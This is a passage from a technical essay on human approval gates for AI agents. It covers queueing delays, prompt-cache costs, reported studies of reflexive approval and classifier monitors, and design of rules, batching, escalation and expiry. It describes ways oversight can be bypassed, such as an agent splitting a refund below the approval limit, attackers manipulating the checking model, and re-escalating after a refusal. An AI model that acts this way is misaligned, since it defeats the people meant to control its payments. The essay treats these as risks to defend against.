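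The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. It also assumes that a single reviewer is always available and takes requests in order, and that nobody withdraws a request. At ten requests an hour or more, the queue grows without limit.

These assumptions don't hold in real offices. Meetings, lunch and nights make waits longer than the formula predicts, while agents that stop until they get an answer make waits shorter because they send no further requests in the meantime. The result is most useful as a warning against planning to keep a reviewer fully occupied.

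If 9.5 requests arrive an hour and each reviewer can decide ten an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the mean time to a decision from two hours to just under eight minutes. But each reviewer is then busy less than half the time, so the company is paying them partly to wait for requests, unless they have other work that they can interrupt.

### The price of reading the context again

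To avoid processing the whole conversation again at every turn, providers keep a *prompt cache*. It stores the intermediate results the model computed for the beginning of a prompt, and a later request that starts with the same text can reuse them at a lower price. If the cache expires during a wait, the agent loses no information, but the company pays to process the conversation again.

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache entry lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. The five minutes run from the start of the request that wrote or last read the entry. If the model takes four minutes to write its answer, only one minute is left, so a two-minute approval can outlast the entry. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its models since GPT-5.6.

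Suppose the agent's conversation has grown to 150,000 tokens. The table compares the price of reading it from the cache with the price of processing it again and caching it for the next turns.

| Model | From the cache | After the cache has expired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.03 | $1.50 | $1.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.03 | $0.75 | $0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.02 | $0.38 | $0.36 |
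| GPT-6 Astra | $0.15 | $1.88 | $1.73 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.03 | $0.38 | $0.35 |

The OpenAI prices date from late September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's higher rate for long prompts applies only above 272,000 tokens.

Waiting costs less with a script than with single tool calls. When the manager approves the refund, lines 6 and 7 run without the model. A script with six gates calls the model again only when it ends, so it loses the cached conversation at most once. An agent that makes single calls returns to the model after every answer and can lose the cache each time. With six 45-minute waits on Claude Opus 5.5, the extra cost is $0.72 for the script and $4.32 for the single calls.

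A developer can pay for a longer cache lifetime. Writing to Anthropic's one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price, compared with 1.25 times for the five-minute cache. For the 150,000 tokens on Opus 5.5, that is $1.20 instead of $0.75. If one 45-minute wait follows, the one-hour cache is cheaper, at a total of $1.23 against $1.50. If the wait lasts all night, both caches expire and the developer has paid the extra $0.45 without saving anything. OpenAI offers a minimum lifetime of 12 hours at 2.5 times the input price. That is still too short for a request sent at 18:30 and answered at 09:00, although OpenAI may keep an entry longer than the minimum.

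The software could also keep the five-minute cache alive by sending a small request just before the cache expires. Each renewal costs $0.03 on Opus 5.5, plus the cost of a little output. Nine renewals cover a 45-minute wait for $0.27, but the method stops saving money after about two hours. Keeping the cache alive overnight would take about 174 renewals and cost $5.22 to avoid a $0.75 charge.

Developers set how long Google keeps a cache, and the default is one hour, according to Google's *Context caching*. For one of its Flash models, Google charges $0.50 per million tokens per hour for storage until the end of 2026. Storing the conversation overnight would cost about $1.09, while processing it again in the morning would cost about $0.11.

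All these sums are small compared with the cost of the reviewer's time. At an assumed labor cost of $40 an hour, the $0.72 for Opus 5.5 pays for about 65 seconds of her time, so saving a cached prompt isn't a good reason to press her for a faster answer.

### What is known about approvals in use

There is much less evidence about *w* than about prices. Anthropic has published two large studies of how people supervise Claude Code, the one on autonomy and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Their published findings cover how often the agent stops and how often users agree, but not how long users took to answer. The waits of 2 and 45 minutes above are therefore illustrations, and a company has to measure its own.

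The team can measure waits from the gate's database if each request's row records when the gate sent the request, when the reviewer opened it, when she decided and when the script resumed. If most of a long wait comes before she opens the request, a better notification might help, but a shorter form won't. The team should also count pending requests, because leaving them out drops the longest waits from the average.

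Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to get approval or confirmation in 11 percent of cases. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21 percent, to clarify a vague request in 13 percent, and to request missing credentials or access in 12 percent. An estimate of *n* that counts only approval gates may therefore miss most of the times the agent waits for a person.

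In the study's sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, Claude judged that 73 percent had a human involved in some way and that 0.8 percent were irreversible. At that rate, a company that required approval only for irreversible calls would pause about one call in 125. The average is a poor guide to customer support, though, because software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Two of the four operations in the refund script are hard to take back, and Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an e-mail to a customer.

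Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Users may have more reason to read a plan, since it arrives less often than a permission prompt and describes a whole piece of work. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

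Many users also turn the prompts off. In the autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which a developer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it works poorly for the refund because the payment goes through before anyone could interrupt it.

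### Reflexive approval

Anthropic tested whether people read what they approve. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed.

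Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, and the result doesn't measure how many safe actions this one blocks. At Gusto, a software company that uses it, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone, since the setting was the same throughout.

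Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

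These results weaken the common assumption that approval gates provide a strong guarantee. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found that 15 requested approval while the agent was running. They judged, but did not measure, that this method gives a strong guarantee and places a high burden on the user. Requiring consent for every sensitive action does little to protect the user if the burden has led them to consent without reading, and Wang and colleagues describe this fatigue too.

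A manager reviewing refunds may respond differently from a developer who wants to get back to her code, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment with refunds. The safest lesson for the refund system is to track how many requests the reviewer gets per hour as carefully as how many minutes the agent waits. The team can also run its own version of the experiment by occasionally sending the reviewer a refund she should refuse, set up so that no money is paid even if she approves it.

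### Fewer gates

The most direct way to shorten T is to let rules settle the easy requests. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) propose first applying rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sending a person only what is left. They sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The `policy` handler in lines 35 to 39 can likewise forbid an action, allow it, or send it to a person. If such rules settle four of the six requests, a task with 45-minute waits takes three and a half hours instead of six and a half.

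The rules remove the quick requests, so the reviewer's workload falls by less than the number of requests does. Suppose that half of her 9.5 requests an hour take about 2 minutes each and the other half about 10. After the rules remove the quick half, 4.75 requests an hour remain, but she can now decide only 6 an hour. The queueing formula gives a mean time to decision of 48 minutes, which is well below two hours but far above the 11 minutes it would be if she could still decide ten an hour.

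To choose which refunds need a gate, a team can compare the cost of a review with the losses it prevents:

p · c · L > r

Here *p* is the probability that the refund is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong refunds that the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss and *r* is the cost of one review. A six-minute review at $40 an hour makes *r* $4. If she catches 80 percent of mistakes, reviewing a $480 refund pays for itself when more than about 1 in 100 such refunds are wrong. For a $30 refund, the threshold is 1 in 6. If she caught only 13.6 percent, like the testers, the threshold for even the $480 refund would be above 6 percent. The calculation leaves out the customer's wait, which counts against the gate, and the chance that someone would repeat a deliberate fraud, which counts in its favor.

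Badly chosen rules can let risky actions run without approval. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that adjusts an action's risk level each time an agent requests it. The level rises by one if the action is irreversible, affects more than ten records or is a batch of more than five items. It falls by one if the action affects a single record, and by one again if it stays within the user's own store. Under those rules, an irreversible $480 refund for one order in the same store would drop from "medium" to "low" and might skip approval, because the published rules don't account for the amount of money. To prevent this, a developer would have to mark the refund as always needing approval or add a rule for the amount.

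An agent can also avoid an approval limit by splitting a large refund into smaller ones. The `policy` handler pays refunds of up to $50 without approval, so ten refunds of $48 would give the customer the full $480 without anyone approving it. This could happen even without any aim of avoiding the limit, since the model might try smaller amounts because a large one was slow. The rule should therefore apply to the total for each order and each customer.

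Some teams will want a classifier instead of fixed rules. Anthropic's classifier in Claude Code targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that the classifier is better than constant confirmation but notes that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent with hidden instructions may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it. In a test with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a payment to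 a customer seems to belong in that category.

No person sees the refunds that rules or classifiers allow. A team can recover some of that scrutiny by sending the manager a random sample of them afterwards, when no customer is waiting for her answer.

### Sending requests together

If the six requests don't depend on one another, the agent can send them all at once. Suppose that each goes to a different reviewer and that the waits are exponential with a mean of 45 minutes, so an answer is equally likely to arrive in the next minute however long the request has been open. With six requests open, the first answer comes after 45/6 minutes on average. Five are then left, and the next answer takes another 45/5 minutes:

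45 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 110 minutes

The same six requests would take 270 minutes if sent one after another. Sending them together cuts the wait to 110 minutes and the whole task from six and a half hours to less than four. Nearly half of those 110 minutes is spent waiting for the slowest reviewer, so a script that can use each answer as it arrives saves a little more time.

The result depends on the reviewers being independent. If all six reviewers are in the same meeting, their answers arrive together, after about 45 minutes on average. If one manager receives all six requests, she needs about 36 minutes to read them at her usual pace, plus the time before she opens the first.

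A script has to be written to request several approvals at once. An ordinary loop that calls `refund` six times would stop at the first call, because it can't continue without a receipt. The script needs an operation that takes a list of refunds, or a way to start several operations and wait for all of them.

A manager can more easily approve a group of requests without reading it than a single request. If the page has one button for all six refunds, the manager may approve a wrong one because the other five look fine. Each refund should have its own decision and its own digest, so that the manager can refuse the third and approve the rest. Grouping can also improve decisions, because a manager who sees six refunds side by side may notice that three went to the same address. It works best with few requests and full details for each, and the testers' results after 50 prompts are a reason to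 keep the groups small.

### Asking early and working during the wait

The refund script knows the order and the amount after line 4. If it has more to read before it can finish, it can send the request first and read while the manager decides:

```
220  order    = look_up_order(ticket.order_id)
221  approval = ask_early("refund", order.id, order.total)   # returns at once
222  history  = read_history(ticket.customer)
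223  photos   = check_photos(ticket)
224  receipt  = refund(order.id, order.total, approval)      # pauses if there is no answer yet
```

If lines 222 and 223 take *b* minutes, the script pauses only for the part of the wait left when they finish. If the wait is exponentially distributed with a mean of 45 minutes and *b* is 20, the mean pause falls to about 29 minutes. These lines can't include sensitive operations, because the gate in lines 210 to 214 holds those while a request is open.

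Line 221 must only request permission. If the gate paid as soon as the manager approved, it could send the money before line 223 found that the photos show a different product. The gate therefore doesn't pay until line 224, where it also rechecks the facts.

When a request is sent early, the manager has less information to decide with. She may approve the refund before line 222 retrieves four earlier claims for the same fault. If the script later finds something relevant to the decision, it should withdraw the request and send a new one with the full facts. Some early requests will also turn out to be unnecessary, wasting the attention she gave them.

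The delimited continuation also lets the agent leave the ticket and start the next one. The agent then handles more tickets in a day, but the first customer waits just as long. An agent that blocks can have only one request open, while one that moves on keeps adding to the queue, and if it sends more than ten requests an hour, the manager never catches up. The gate should limit the number of open requests per reviewer and, at the limit, give the agent tickets that need no approval.

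### Escalation and expiry

When the manager doesn't answer, the gate can escalate the request by also sending it to someone else. If a second reviewer receives it after 30 minutes, and each would independently take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 45 minutes to answer, escalation cuts the mean wait modestly, from 45 to about 33 minutes. It also adds many interruptions, because about half of all requests reach the second reviewer.

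Escalation helps much more when the first reviewer is away. The request sent at 18:30 could go to a colleague in another time zone at 19:00 and might get an answer by 19:45 instead of 09:00 the next day. The exponential model doesn't capture this because its expected wait is the same whether the manager has gone home or is about to reply. A gate configured with the reviewers' working hours can skip the 30-minute wait and send evening requests straight to whoever is on duty.

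The second reviewer may know less about the customer and the refund policy, and either reviewer may approve quickly, assuming the other has read the details. The page should show that the request is an escalation and who received it first. The second reviewer also needs the authority to approve that amount. A request should escalate only when a reviewer doesn't respond. If a refusal also triggered escalation, the agent could go from one manager to the next until someone agreed.

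Expiry caps the wait but doesn't shorten a typical one. With exponential waits of 45 minutes on average, a two-hour deadline lowers the mean by only about three minutes, and about 7 percent of requests expire. Those customers get nothing until the agent asks again, and the manager has to do a second review. A four-hour deadline would cancel every request sent at 18:30 before the manager arrived in the morning, so the clock should count only working hours unless the facts behind the refund change overnight.

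A deadline can also make the decision worse. A manager with ten requests about to expire has a reason to approve them all, and a countdown on the page makes that more likely. The gate should escalate well before the deadline, so that one hurried person isn't left to decide in the last minutes. If the deadline passes without a decision, the refund must not go ahead by default. Otherwise, refunds that nobody had reviewed would be paid automatically, and an agent could get any refund approved by sending the request at 18:30.
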